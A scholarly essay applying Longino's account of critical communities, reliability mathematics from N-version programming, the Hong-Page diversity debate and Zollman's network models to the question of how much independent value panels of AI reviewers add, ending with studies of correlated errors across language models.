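The last norm is equality of intellectual authority, which Longino later called "tempered" equality. Agreement should come from a discussion that includes all the relevant perspectives, not from political or economic power or the exclusion of critics. She does not mean that everyone deserves equal authority on every question regardless of training or past record. People can break this norm while appearing to honour it. Eigi (2019), in *How to think about shared norms and pluralism without circularity*, cites research on public consultations about adapting to climate change, where experts may be tempted to contain the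 public's contributions and steer them towards results the experts have already chosen. Eigi contrasts this with the Arctic Climate Impact Assessment of 2005, where Indigenous people, who knew a great deal about local snow, ice and seasonal weather, helped to write and review parts of the report.

### Which differences between critics matter

For Longino's purposes, a useful critic is someone who does not share an assumption that the others make, whether or not the critic reaches a different conclusion. Two archaeologists who both interpret stone tools as hunting equipment might argue for years about whether a stone was a spearhead or a butcher's knife without asking whether it had anything to do with hunting. Two others might agree that it was a knife, but for different reasons, and each could then challenge the other's reasons. The variety of a group's answers is therefore a poor guide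 to how many of its assumptions are open to challenge, whether its members are archaeologists or AI reviewers.

Belonging to a different social group is not enough either. Okruhlik denies that her argument depends on women having a different psychology or their own "ways of knowing". She says the feminist critics she discusses worked from a different social and political viewpoint but were no more intuitive or holistic than other scientists. Men could have proposed the same theories, but she thinks it is no accident that they appeared as women gained political power and entered universities in larger numbers. Longino's *Can there be a feminist science?* (1987) had similarly focused on the process of inquiry rather than defining feminist science by the content of its theories. Group membership is a clue to someone's likely assumptions. A woman who learned anthropology from hunting theorists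 may have picked up all their assumptions, and a man who has lived among people who eat mostly plants may have lost some of them.

Kristen Intemann, a philosopher of science, thinks this gives too little weight to social position. She draws on standpoint theory, which holds that people in a subordinate position can come to understand some things better than those above them. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Science*, she argues that scientists from "relevantly diverse social positions" bring experiences that make a community examine its assumptions more rigorously. If so, a community should look for people with relevant experience, not merely unusual opinions. A nurse who has watched doctors dismiss women's reports of pain can cite particular cases, and she will probably recognise the next one sooner than a colleague who has only read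 about the problem, though he may believe in it just as firmly.

Those who want to keep Longino's account can accept most of this. Potter thinks that feminist empiricism can accommodate the central insight of standpoint theory, that some knowledge claims benefit from the standpoint in which they arise. Okruhlik attributes the advantage to a community that includes a woman's standpoint along with others, rather than to the individual woman. She also mentions the usual difficulty for standpoint theory, that poor and rich women, or black and white women, occupy different positions, and it is hard to say whose view should prevail. If no single position has to be best, the two theories are compatible. Intemann's account explains how people come to have different assumptions, and Longino's explains what a community gains from them. Intemann still has a practical point, since a community that wants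 critics with unusual assumptions has to find them, and their experience may be the best indication of where to look.

### Does every dissenter deserve an answer?

A community that needs critics with different assumptions seems to need some whose views are offensive. Hicks's *Pernicious diversity, neutrality, and right values* quotes Longino's statement in *The Fate of Knowledge* that dissenting voices "must be cultivated". Longino was concerned about the exclusion of women and some racial minorities from science, but her four norms are not specific to excluded groups. In a community of egalitarians, a Nazi race scientist would have very different assumptions from everyone else. Hicks raised this problem in 2011 as a philosophical puzzle, and now considers it urgent because of hereditarianism, the attempt to explain racial disparities by innate biological differences.

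The usual reply is that critics also have a duty of uptake. Longino says that people who press a criticism must take account of the responses to it, and she faults creationists for not doing so. On this reply, the community may ignore racist scientists because those scientists have ignored the objections to their work.

Hicks thinks this would be hard to establish. The main objections to hereditarianism have large technical literatures, and judging whether its defenders have answered them would take time and specialist knowledge. The defenders would also dispute the verdict. They already say that it is their opponents who refuse to listen, because those opponents treat the research as taboo. Hicks believes this is false, since mainstream journals have regularly published such work, but anyone who relies on the uptake norm will have to argue about it.

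Hicks mainly objects that uptake "misses the point". When people give a reason for excluding someone, they show what they object to. Citing a failure of uptake suggests that Nazi scientists are objectionable because they do not listen, and it gives no reason to exclude a Nazi who patiently answered every critic. Hicks writes that "the problem with Nazis is that they are Nazis" and that their moral views are reason enough to marginalise them.

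The philosopher Kristina Rolin gives a different reply, based on the norm of tempered equality. She argues that racist and sexist ideologies violate this norm because they undermine some people's intellectual authority on the basis of who they are. Whether this reply works depends on what equality means. Hicks earlier read the norm as formal equality, which gives a racist the same standing as any other member. Hicks now argues for a more substantive ideal, in which people relate to one another as moral equals. That ideal excludes racist science, but it is a political value, and Hicks accepts that appealing to it means giving up the idea that science should be value-neutral.

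Rolin's reply seems the better one for Longino, because it connects the moral objection to the purpose of criticism. If half of a seminar believes that the other half is innately less intelligent, it will probably discount their objections, and the seminar will lose criticism that it needed. Longino could also say that a community needs someone to question an assumption only until people are aware of it and have examined the alternatives. Biologists have known about hereditarian assumptions for a long time, so another hereditarian is unlikely to reveal anything. But an orthodox majority could misuse this argument by claiming that it has already heard whatever a dissenter has to say. The argument also doesn't answer Hicks's moral point, because a community might have good moral reasons to exclude someone who would have taught it something.

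Other critics think Longino asks scientists to be too responsive. The philosopher Alvin Goldman has suggested that science benefits from some dogmatism. A new theory often conflicts with a few observations at first, and if its supporters give up immediately, nobody will find out how good it is. The physicians who went on looking for bacteria after the 1954 ulcer study were stubborn in this way, and they were right. Borgerson (2009), in *Amending and Defending Critical Contextual Empiricism*, defends Longino against Goldman. In her version of the norms, the community as a whole must be responsive to criticism, which leaves room for stubborn individuals. One scientist can go on defending a theory while others look into the objections, as long as she does not control the journals or the funding. The defence is weaker when everyone is stubborn about the same thing, as the craniometers were.

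The duty to respond also gives people an incentive to produce criticism in bad faith. The epidemiologist David Michaels has described how companies manufacture uncertainty about the dangers of their products. A company can pay for a reanalysis of the data every year, and if scientists have to answer each one, they may never reach a conclusion that regulators can act on. Borgerson thinks some medical research has appeared to satisfy all four norms even though social interests had seriously compromised it. She would require people who present their ideas to disclose all relevant information, including competing interests. She would also require members to submit their ideas for criticism if they want the community to recognise those ideas as knowledge.

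Disclosure helps readers decide how closely to check a study, but it doesn't show that the study is wrong. The duty to submit ideas for criticism may be more useful, because a company could not claim that a product is safe based on results it keeps to itself. But two of Borgerson's other amendments could make the problem worse. She would let outsiders take part if they share at least one of a community's standards, which hired experts nearly always do, and she wants communities to cultivate people who express strong dissent. Longino's requirement that critics take account of the replies is probably the best protection against manufactured doubt, since scientists no longer owe a reply to a company that repeats an objection they have already answered. As Hicks's example shows, though, it is hard to get people to agree on whether an objection has been answered.

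### Criticising a community's goals and standards

People who want a community to change its goals face another obstacle. Lari (2024), in *What counts as relevant criticism?*, finds two conflicting principles in Longino's work. The first is that a community's goals are open to criticism, and its members must respond by defending or revising them. The second is that members have to respond only to criticism that is relevant to their goals. Feminist economists have argued that economics should study housework, child-rearing and other unpaid work, because people need this work to survive. Mainstream economists owe them an answer under the first principle but can ignore them under the second, because the criticism doesn't help mainstream economists achieve their goals.

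Lari's solution is to separate two levels of discussion. Economists discussing a model of prices may reasonably ignore someone who thinks they should be studying childcare. But in a discussion about what economics is for, the same critic can appeal to the general goals of science, and the economists should answer her if her conception of those goals is reasonable. This division makes sense in economics, where people can tell fairly easily whether they are discussing a price or the purpose of the discipline. It helps less in philosophy, because the purpose of philosophy is itself a philosophical question. Someone who says that ethics should describe good character instead of producing rules for action is doing ethics and also criticising the goals of many people who work on it.

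Eigi describes Anna Leuschner's objection that Longino's account is circular. A community needs objective standards to decide which perspectives are relevant, but it can get objective standards only by including the relevant perspectives. If its existing standards are biased, they may keep out the people who would have noticed the bias. Leuschner proposes that political decisions should settle a community's membership case by case, and gives the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change as a successful example.

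Eigi replies that inviting people is not enough if the experts then ignore them, and looks for an account of shared norms that avoids the circle. Eigi takes one from Isabelle Peschard, in which members of a community must recognise that they owe one another answers but do not have to share particular beliefs or methods. Someone who rejects half of a field's methods can still belong to it if she answers questions about her own claims and the others answer her questions. The community can then begin with imperfect standards and improve them as it takes in new members.

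A community of critics still has to decide whom to answer. Sample (2023), in *Critical Contextual Empiricism and the Politics of Knowledge*, argues that any theory of how people should acquire knowledge excludes some people, including some who are honest and able to reason. During the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, supporters of hydroxychloroquine resented the authorities' preference for randomised trials over anecdotes. Sample concludes that Longino's norms rest on a form of political liberalism that she should defend openly. He may well be right that the norms have a political side, but her argument about hidden assumptions does not depend on it, because someone with no interest in democracy could still want to know what they are taking for granted.

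People can also agree on a standard and apply it unfairly without realising it. Lee and Schunn describe a classic study in which researchers took articles published in prestigious psychology journals and resubmitted them to the same journals under invented names and with the addresses of little-known institutions. The journals rejected nearly 90% of them, compared with their usual 80%, although articles they had already accepted should have done better than average. Some of this may be due to chance, since two reviewers often disagree about the same paper. But the reviewers cited serious flaws in method. They seem to have believed they were applying a proper standard, and editors reading their reports would have seen nothing unusual.

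Lee and Schunn argue that Longino's theory of evidence already covers this sort of bias, though her norms might appear to miss it because everyone accepts the rule that methods should be sound. They treat the manuscript as data and the claim that it is poor work as a hypothesis. The reviewer needs background assumptions to get from one to the other, and these may include beliefs about which universities produce careful research. If all the reviewers hold these beliefs, no one will mention them, just as none of the hunting theorists mentioned theirs.

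A psychologist with an unusual theory of memory can challenge what other psychologists believe about memory, but she may share all their beliefs about what good work looks like and who does it. Lee and Schunn therefore also call for diversity in people's beliefs about the community's culture and norms.

One example comes from philosophy. Raters who did not know the hypothesis coded 423 reviews of papers for the 2007 conference of the Cognitive Science Society, which both philosophers and psychologists attend. The two disciplines did not differ significantly in how much praise or criticism their reviews contained. But 13% of the philosophy reviews included inflammatory comments, compared with 7% of the psychology reviews, and the figure was almost a third among philosophy reviews that recommended rejection. The philosophy percentages represent only about fifteen reviews, all from one conference,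 so they are weak evidence about philosophers in general. Still, a philosopher who has reviewed only for other philosophers may assume that rigorous criticism is normally scornful, and a psychologist on the same committee could correct him.

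## How much each further critic adds

If Longino is right, a community learns more from a critic who questions its assumptions than from one who shares them. Probability theory gives a way to calculate how much more, given how often the critics err together. The answer also depends on whether the panel averages its members' judgments, so that everyone's errors affect the result, or collects the faults they find, so that one alert critic can be enough.

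### Averaging judgments that share errors

Suppose ten copies of a model each score an argument from 0 to 100 for how well its premises support its conclusion, and the system averages the scores. Assume that a correct score exists and that each copy's error averages zero over many arguments. Let σ² be the variance of these errors, which is the average of their squares. Let r be the correlation between the errors of any two copies. The correlation is 0 if one copy's error doesn't help predict the other's, and 1 if the two errors are always equal.

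The error of the mean is the sum of the n individual errors divided by n. The variance of that sum is nσ² for the individual errors, plus rσ² for each ordered pair of different critics, and there are n(n − 1) such pairs. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the mean:

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

For m independent critics r is 0, and the variance of their mean is σ²/m. Setting the two expressions equal gives the effective number of critics, the number of independent critics whose average would be just as accurate:

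m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

At r = 0.5, ten critics are worth 10/5.5, or about 1.8 independent ones. The second critic raises the effective number, m, from 1 to 1.33, while the tenth adds less than 0.02. As n grows, m approaches 1/r, which is 2 in this case, so no number of critics is worth more than two independent ones.

The ceiling exists because averaging cancels only the errors that differ between copies. At r = 0.5, half of the variance might come from something all the copies share, such as a bias toward a certain style of argument, and half from random sampling. If a single copy's score has a standard deviation of 10 points around the correct score, averaging the scores of ten copies reduces it to 7.4 points, and averaging a million reduces it only to 7.1.

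Adding an outsider who is as accurate as one copy, but whose errors are unrelated to the copies' errors, raises the effective number from 1.8 to 2.8 if the system gives the outsider's score about a third of the total weight. An eleventh copy would have added 0.015. Even an outsider with twice the error variance adds 0.5 if the system weights the scores properly. If the system instead weights all eleven scores equally, adding the more accurate outsider raises the effective number only to 2.2, because the ten copies get most of the weight even though they share errors.

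The formula leaves out constant bias. If every copy scores every argument for impartial ethics ten points too high, the mean will be ten points too high as well, and r may be small all the same. Nobody can calculate r without knowing the correct scores, which philosophers do not have. (Published figures for how often two language models give the same wrong answer are not values of r either, so one cannot simply put them into the formula.)

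On a single question, the squared error of a group's mean guess exactly equals the average squared error of its members minus the spread of their guesses, which is the average squared difference from the mean. The economist Lu Hong and the social scientist Scott Page call this the diversity prediction theorem. Suppose the truth is 10 and three people guess 7, 12 and 14. Their mean is 11, so the group's squared error is 1. The individual squared errors are 9, 4 and 16, which average 9.67. The guesses differ from their mean by 4, 1 and 3, so the spread is the average of 16, 1 and 9, or 8.67. Subtracting the spread from the average error gives the group's squared error of 1.

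The rule holds for any set of guesses. Each person's error is her distance from the group mean plus the mean's distance from the truth. Squaring this sum produces a cross term, which averages to zero because the distances from the mean add up to zero. So the group's squared error is never larger than the members' average squared error. If all three had guessed 14, the spread would be zero and the group would be as wrong as each member.

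Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, explains why it is a mistake to conclude that more spread means less error. The average error and the spread both depend on the same guesses, so changing one generally changes the other. If the third person guesses 20 instead of 14, the spread more than triples, to 28.67, but the average error rises to 37.67 and the group's error goes from 1 to 9. Romaniega quotes a lecture in which Page makes this mistake, though he grants that Page is clear about the point elsewhere. A copy that disagrees only because someone told it to may likewise increase the spread and leave the panel further from the truth.

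### Finding flaws

Averaging is a poor way to combine reviews of an argument. If nine of the ten copies accept step 4 of the argument about parents and the tenth explains why it does not follow, the system should correct step 4. Provided that the system can recognise a good objection, the chance that a flaw goes uncorrected is the chance that every critic misses it.

Software engineers worked out the relevant mathematics for N-version programming, in which several people each write a program to the same specification and a voter takes the majority output. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, studied what happens when the programs fail together. Their model centers on the "intensity of coincident errors", which is in effect the probability, for each input, that a randomly chosen program fails on it. The same model describes reviewing if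 flaws replace inputs and critics replace programs.

Suppose half of all flaws are easy and half are hard, and a copy misses each easy flaw with probability 0.1 and each hard flaw with probability 0.9. One copy then misses 50% of flaws on average. Two copies both miss 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 of the easy flaws and 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 of the hard ones, which averages 41% of all flaws. If their misses were independent across all flaws, both would miss 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%.

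Copies have correlated errors whenever some flaws are harder for them than others, even though they read separately and sample at random. For any particular flaw, their misses are independent. But if one copy missed a flaw, that flaw is 90% likely to be a hard one, which raises the chance that the other copy missed it too from 50% to 82%. In general, the chance that both miss a flaw equals the square of the average miss rate plus the variance of the miss rate across flaws, which here is 0.25 + 0.16 = 0.41.

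The difference grows with the size of the panel. A panel of ten copies misses about 17% of the flaws, whereas a panel of ten independent critics would miss about 0.1%. Nearly all the flaws the ten copies miss are hard, so an eleventh copy will catch only a tenth of them. It takes 22 copies to get the panel's miss rate below 5%, and 38 to get it below 1%.

The benefit of adding critics has no ceiling, unlike that of averaging, as long as every flaw has some chance of being noticed. But a flaw that every copy is certain to miss will remain however many copies there are. If one flaw in ten is of this kind, a million copies will leave at least 10% of the flaws in place.

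These figures also affect how strongly the copies' approval supports an argument. Suppose half of all arguments contain a flaw, which is equally likely to be easy or hard to find, and copies never object to a sound argument. An argument that ten copies approve still has about a 15% chance of being flawed. Someone who assumed that the copies miss flaws independently would estimate 0.1%.

Real critics sometimes object to sound arguments. If each copy independently raises a spurious objection 10% of the time, then ten copies will produce at least one 65% of the time. An engineer can often dismiss a bad objection by running the program. In philosophy, it may take longer to decide whether an objection is valid than it took to think of it, so a large panel can take more time than it saves.

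### A critic with the opposite weaknesses

Eckhardt and Lee's model treats all critics as draws from one population. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) generalises it to programs developed by different methods, where an input may be hard for one method and easy for another. The chance that two critics both miss a flaw is then the product of their average miss rates plus the covariance of their miss rates across flaws. The covariance is positive if the critics find the same flaws hard, and negative if each is good at finding the flaws the other tends to miss.

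The table shows what different partners would add to the copy in the example.

| Second critic | Misses of flaws easy for the copy | Misses of flaws hard for the copy | Average miss rate | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another copy | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| Critic who finds all flaws equally hard | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Critic with the opposite profile | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| Weaker critic | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.265 |

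The critic with the opposite profile is no better than the copy on average, yet together they miss only 9% of the flaws, compared with 25% for independent critics. The weaker critic scores lower than the copy, so a developer who chooses reviewers by their individual scores would reject it, even though pairing it with the copy catches far more flaws than pairing the copy with a second copy.

Five critics of each opposite kind would all miss about six flaws in a million. This calculation requires the two kinds to have perfectly complementary weaknesses, with no flaw that is hard for both. But an assumption that everyone shares is hard for both by definition.

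Training can improve each critic but increase the share of flaws that they all miss. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines this trade-off for programs, which debugging makes more reliable but may also make more alike. Suppose a developer trains the two opposite critics on the same corrections until each misses 5% of one kind of flaw and 60% of the other, and the same kind is now harder for both. Each critic's average miss rate has fallen from 50% to 32.5%, but the share of flaws that both miss has doubled from 9% to 18%.

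### Do people who work separately err independently?

Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) tested whether programmers who work separately make unrelated mistakes. Twenty-seven students, 9 at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program from the same specification for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the project with one another. The researchers accepted a program only after it passed 200 randomly generated tests, with a different set for each program.

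Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million further tests and compared the outputs with those of a program that had already undergone several million tests. Six of the students' programs never failed, and the worst succeeded on 99% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. Knight and Leveson's statistical analysis implies that this would have happened on about 126 tests if the failures had been independent, roughly a tenth as many.

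Some pairs were much worse than that. One program from Irvine failed on 936 tests, including all 323 that a program from Virginia failed. If their failures had been independent, the two would probably not have shared even one. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles. This is true in exact arithmetic but fails in borderline cases when a computer rounds the numbers. Others had to check whether three points lie on a straight line and remembered only one of the two angles that show it. The students made these errors without copying each other. They found the same things difficult, as Eckhardt and Lee's model would suggest.

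Knight and Leveson suggest another explanation. Compilers and routine tests may catch the unusual mistakes, so that the common ones make up a larger share of what remains. If so, a panel of copies has a similar problem when an AI system checks its own draft before sending it out. The system will have removed the flaws it can easily spot, so the reviewers will mostly face flaws that are hard for both it and them to spot.

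The experiment covered one short program, and most of the programmers had little professional experience, although the most experienced real-time programmer among them also made several of the common mistakes. Advocates of N-version programming attacked the work, and the researchers defended it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accusing some critics of misdescribing it. The researchers did not conclude that extra versions are useless. No more than eight programs failed on any test, so a majority vote of all 27 would have been right on all one million tests. But the calculation people had used to predict how reliable a small set of programs would be did fail.

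Measurement can't easily replace that calculation. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* argues that no experiment can justify assuming independence when failure rates are extremely low. Checking a claim that ten reviewers together miss only one flaw in a million would require millions of known flaws. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that language models have made extra versions of a program cheap and that people have started experimenting with large numbers of them, which makes the question practical again.

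### Hong and Page on diversity and ability

So far the critics have worked separately, but they can also build on each other's partial results. According to a famous argument, variety then matters more than skill. Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, model the solvers as simple search procedures. Each of 2,000 points on a circle has a random value between 0 and 100, and the solvers look for a high one. A solver with the rule (1, 4, 11) looks one place ahead and moves there if the value is higher. Otherwise it tries four places ahead, then eleven, and it stops when none of the three is an improvement. In a group, each solver starts where the last one stopped, and the search ends only when none of them can find a higher value from the same point.

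When solvers could look up to twelve places ahead, groups of the ten best solvers reached an average value of 92.56, and groups of ten random solvers reached 94.53. The best solvers had similar rules and tended to get stuck at the same points. The random groups in this simulation had more variety with little loss of ability, because in a typical run the best solver in the whole population scored 87.3 working alone and the worst scored 84.3.

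Hong and Page also prove a theorem about solvers drawn at random from a population, with repeats allowed. They assume that no solver ever makes a solution worse, that each solver sometimes fails to find the best solution, that every solution except the best can be improved by at least one solver, and that one solver is better on average than all the rest. Under these assumptions, with probability one, there are two numbers, N₁ and a larger N, such that N₁ randomly drawn solvers do better together than the best N₁ out of N drawn solvers.

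Abigail Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), explains the proof with a die. Each face stands for one of six solvers, and solver 1 is the best. A group chosen by fifty rolls will almost certainly include all six solvers, who between them never get stuck. If the die is rolled 10,000 times instead, the best fifty solvers will almost certainly all be copies of solver 1, which does sometimes get stuck, and in this model fifty copies do exactly as well as one. Thompson objects that the proof is barely more than a restatement of its assumptions, because it shows that a group containing the best solver and everybody else beats the best solver alone.

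She also found that the theorem is false as Hong and Page stated it. If two solutions can have the same value, solvers may swap one for the other without improving anything, and the group can fail to reach the best solution. Assuming that no two solutions are equally good repairs the theorem, but the simulation probably does not satisfy its conditions anyway, since all the solvers are likely to get stuck at some solution other than the best one. Hong and Page do say that the "best" solvers are identical only because they prove a simple version of the theorem, and that in a more general version they are merely similar.

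The theorem's most important assumption here is that extra copies of a critic add nothing. Thompson calls this artificial because it rules out any intelligent division of work, and Romaniega points out that it would make a hundred copies of the mathematician Terence Tao no more useful than one. The assumption is partly true of language models, since a second copy helps with slips but hardly at all with blind spots. The theorem can't be used to work out how useful copies are, because it assumes from the start that they are useless.

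Thompson's objection to the simulation is less convincing. She reran it with groups chosen to be as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's own measure, and these did worse than the median random group. She concluded that randomness explains the result better than diversity does. The philosopher Daniel Singer replied in *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* (2019), defending the original interpretation and saying that people need to be clearer about how they measure diversity. Hong and Page's measure is odd because it compares two rules position by position, so (5, 6, 9) and (9, 5, 6) count as completely different even though both solvers check the same three places and get stuck at the same points. A group that scores highly on this measure may therefore lack the kind of variety that helps.

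Other writers are divided. *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* (2017) rejects most of Thompson's criticisms as wrong or irrelevant but accepts that she was right to draw attention to randomization. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* reports a replication and concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that these models do not reliably show when. According to *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?*, an earlier study of people by Krause and colleagues confirmed the prediction when participants estimated the number of marbles in a jar, but not when the same participants worked on an abstract statistical problem.

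The conclusion also depends on how well a group handles bad suggestions. Romaniega proves an opposing theorem, that able groups beat diverse ones. In his version, one member of the diverse group makes one solution worse, and the search ends if one member reverses another's change. The diverse group then sometimes stops short of the best solution, while the able group always finds it. His assumptions favour his conclusion as much as Hong and Page's favour theirs, but philosophers will recognise the kind of group he describes, because they often disagree about which of two solutions is better. Hong and Page assume that all their solvers agree about this.

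### When critics should not hear each other

Communication can also end useful disagreement. The philosopher of science Kevin Zollman showed this in computer models published in 2007 and 2010. The simulated scientists choose between an established treatment, whose success rate they know, and a new one that may be better. In each round they use the treatment they think is better, see the results, and share them with the colleagues they are connected to. The new treatment produces evidence only when someone uses it, so if it is better but everyone gives it up, they never discover their mistake.

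In an invented example, the old treatment works 50% of the time and the new one 60%. Four laboratories each try the new one on ten patients. By bad luck, laboratory A has one success, while B, C and D have six each. If all four share their results, they see 19 successes in 40 patients, or 47.5%, and they all return permanently to the old treatment.

Now suppose the laboratories stand in a ring, and each hears only from its two neighbours. A, B and D know about A's bad result, and each sees 13 successes in 30, so they stop using the new treatment. But C hears only from B and D, sees 18 successes in 30, and carries on. If C then has six successes in each of its next three trials, B and D will have seen 31 successes in 60 and will start using the treatment again. Their results will eventually persuade A to do the same.

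Zollman found that sparsely connected communities were more likely to settle on the better treatment but took longer to do it. Not knowing A's result keeps C from being misled by it, but if the new treatment were really worse, C would miss a sound warning. The benefit of sparse connections is small when one treatment is much better than the other, because misleading results are then rare. Zollman also found that strong initial convictions could have the same effect as poor communication. With both, though, the scientists might go on disagreeing for far too long. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* extends the idea to group problem solving in general, where disagreement should last long enough for people to explore the alternatives and then end.

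Zollman's example is peptic ulcers. Researchers might have found the bacterial cause sooner if some of them had never read the 1954 study.

The model is another reason to let the ten reviewers finish their reports before they see one another's. A copy that has noticed that the rule is applied unevenly can then develop this objection before it sees nine approving reports, which would give it a reason to drop the objection. Isolation cannot help if none of the ten would have noticed the problem. It also helps philosophers less than it helps Zollman's scientists, who keep getting new evidence from their patients.

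## What errors and opinions language models share

Ten copies of one model may all miss the same flaw, and adding a different model will help only if that model catches it. Researchers have measured how often models make the same mistakes, mostly on questions with known answers, and have found a good deal of overlap even between models from rival companies. Some possible causes of this overlap would also lead unrelated people to make the same mistakes. On philosophical questions, nobody has an answer key, so when models agree it is hard to tell whether they are right or making the same mistake.

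### Why models make the same mistakes

When a model answers the same question many times, its answers scatter around an average that may itself be wrong. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) separates these two sources of error in Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of quantities such as the number of piano tuners in a city. For each small model, the deviations of separate answers from the model's average had practically no correlation (between -0.01 and 0.03), so averaging enough answers would remove the scatter and leave only the error in the average itself.

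Different models also tended to overestimate or underestimate on the same questions. Their average errors correlated at 0.83 across 105 pairs of models, or about 0.65 when the influence of extreme quantities was limited. Models from the same family were not noticeably more alike than models from different families.

Developers train their models on much of the same text from the web, including text that other models wrote, and some build a new model on the weights of an old one. Post-training may matter more than shared text or weights. *Narrowing the Horizon* (Peter, Simperl and Devlin, 2026) reviews earlier research and reports that it most consistently identifies post-training as the main reason models' outputs become less varied. If the raters at different companies have similar tastes, post-training will push their models towards the same answers.

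Shared errors also have causes unrelated to training. Knight and Leveson's students made the same programming mistakes without copying each other, because the same parts of the task were difficult for all of them. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors among models that grade work against a rubric. It lists shared training as one possible cause, along with overly literal reading, unstated grading conventions and disagreement among the human raters, but states that its data cannot separate these causes.

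### Hundreds of models on the same exams

Kim, Garg and colleagues studied over 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). For each pair of models, they took the multiple-choice questions that both got wrong and measured how often the two chose the same wrong option. If two models both fail 20 questions and choose the same wrong option on 12 of them, their agreement rate is 60%. They left out questions that either model got right, because two accurate models agree on most questions by being right.

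On Stanford's Helm leaderboard, 71 models answered 14,042 questions with three wrong options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, whereas models choosing randomly among the wrong options would have agreed a third of the time. On a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, 349 models answered 12,032 questions, most of which had ten options. The average agreement there was 42.3%, compared with 12.7% for random choice. On both leaderboards, nearly every pair of models agreed more often than random choice would predict.

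Kim and colleagues then estimated what makes two models' errors more alike. On Helm, two models of average accuracy from different companies gave the same wrong answer to about 60% of the questions both got wrong. That rate was only 2 percentage points higher if the models came from the same company, but 13.5 points higher if both were one standard deviation more accurate than average. On the Hugging Face leaderboard the effects were closer in size, at 7 points for the same company, 8 for the same base architecture and 5 for higher accuracy in both models. A company's name is therefore an unreliable guide to how different its model is. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection between the models.

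Two models with a high agreement rate are not necessarily poor critics of each other, because the rate measures how often they give the same wrong answer when both fail, not how often both fail. Suppose each model fails 20 questions out of 100, but only 4 of the same ones. If they give the same wrong answer to all 4, their agreement rate is 100%, yet each model still answers correctly 16 of the 20 questions that the other gets wrong.

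Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use a measure that takes both into account. They compare how often two models give the same answer with how often they would do so if they were independent and just as accurate:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If they were independent, both would be right 64% of the time, and they would choose the same wrong option 0.2 × 0.2 / 3, or 1.3%, of the time. Their expected agreement is therefore 65.3%. If they agree on 79% of the questions, their similarity is (79 − 65.3) / (100 − 65.3), or about 0.39. The full version of the measure uses the probability each model assigns to every option, so two models that split their probability between the same two answers count as similar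 even if their final answers differ.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Question difficulty explained little of this trend, since models were only slightly more similar on harder questions. The trend was stronger among models post-trained to follow instructions, which is consistent with the suspicion about post-training but doesn't confirm it.

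Nine models also graded the written answers of 39 models without seeing the correct answers. They gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the analysis controlled for accuracy. A critic like this lets an error pass because it would have made the same one. For example, Qwen2.5-72B rated a small model from its own family as 71% correct and a larger Llama model as 67% correct, although on the multiple-choice version of the questions the small model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

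When a small model labelled examples to train a larger one, the larger model improved most on tasks where the two had initially differed most. Goel and colleagues warn that these results are correlations. To show that similarity causes the problems, someone would have to make a model less similar to others without making it worse, and nobody has a reliable way to do that.

### Near misses and tempting answers

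Two models can agree on a wrong answer without sharing a defect. Kim and colleagues point out that some wrong answers are closer to right than others, and that accurate models may prefer them. Suppose a question asks how many days a visitor spends in a town if she arrives on the morning of 3 May and leaves on the night of 12 May. The answer is 10, and the wrong options are 9, 40 and 300. Anyone who just subtracts 3 from 12 will choose 9, and nobody who understands the question will choose 300. Two competent solvers who make a mistake will therefore both choose 9, while two who guess will often choose different answers. Agreement on errors would then rise with accuracy even if the solvers had learned arithmetic from different books.

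Law exams contain many such traps. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, often because it was an attractive one. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, whereas the best single model was right on 90.5%. But at least one of the 15 had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, so on nearly every question some model was in a position to object to a wrong answer. (Some of those lone correct answers were probably lucky guesses.)

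Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried to account for wrong answers that attract models in general. They had 38 models answer ten sets of questions, and for each pair they used the other 36 to estimate how strong this attraction was. On average, pairs still shared more wrong answers than the estimate predicted. Tieman and Markou also measured how many patterns a pair's writing had in common by checking how much better the two models' texts compressed together than separately. On a scale where 0 is the predicted level of shared wrong answers and 1 is the maximum, the excess was 0.167 for the pairs with the most patterns in common and 0.086 for those with the fewest.

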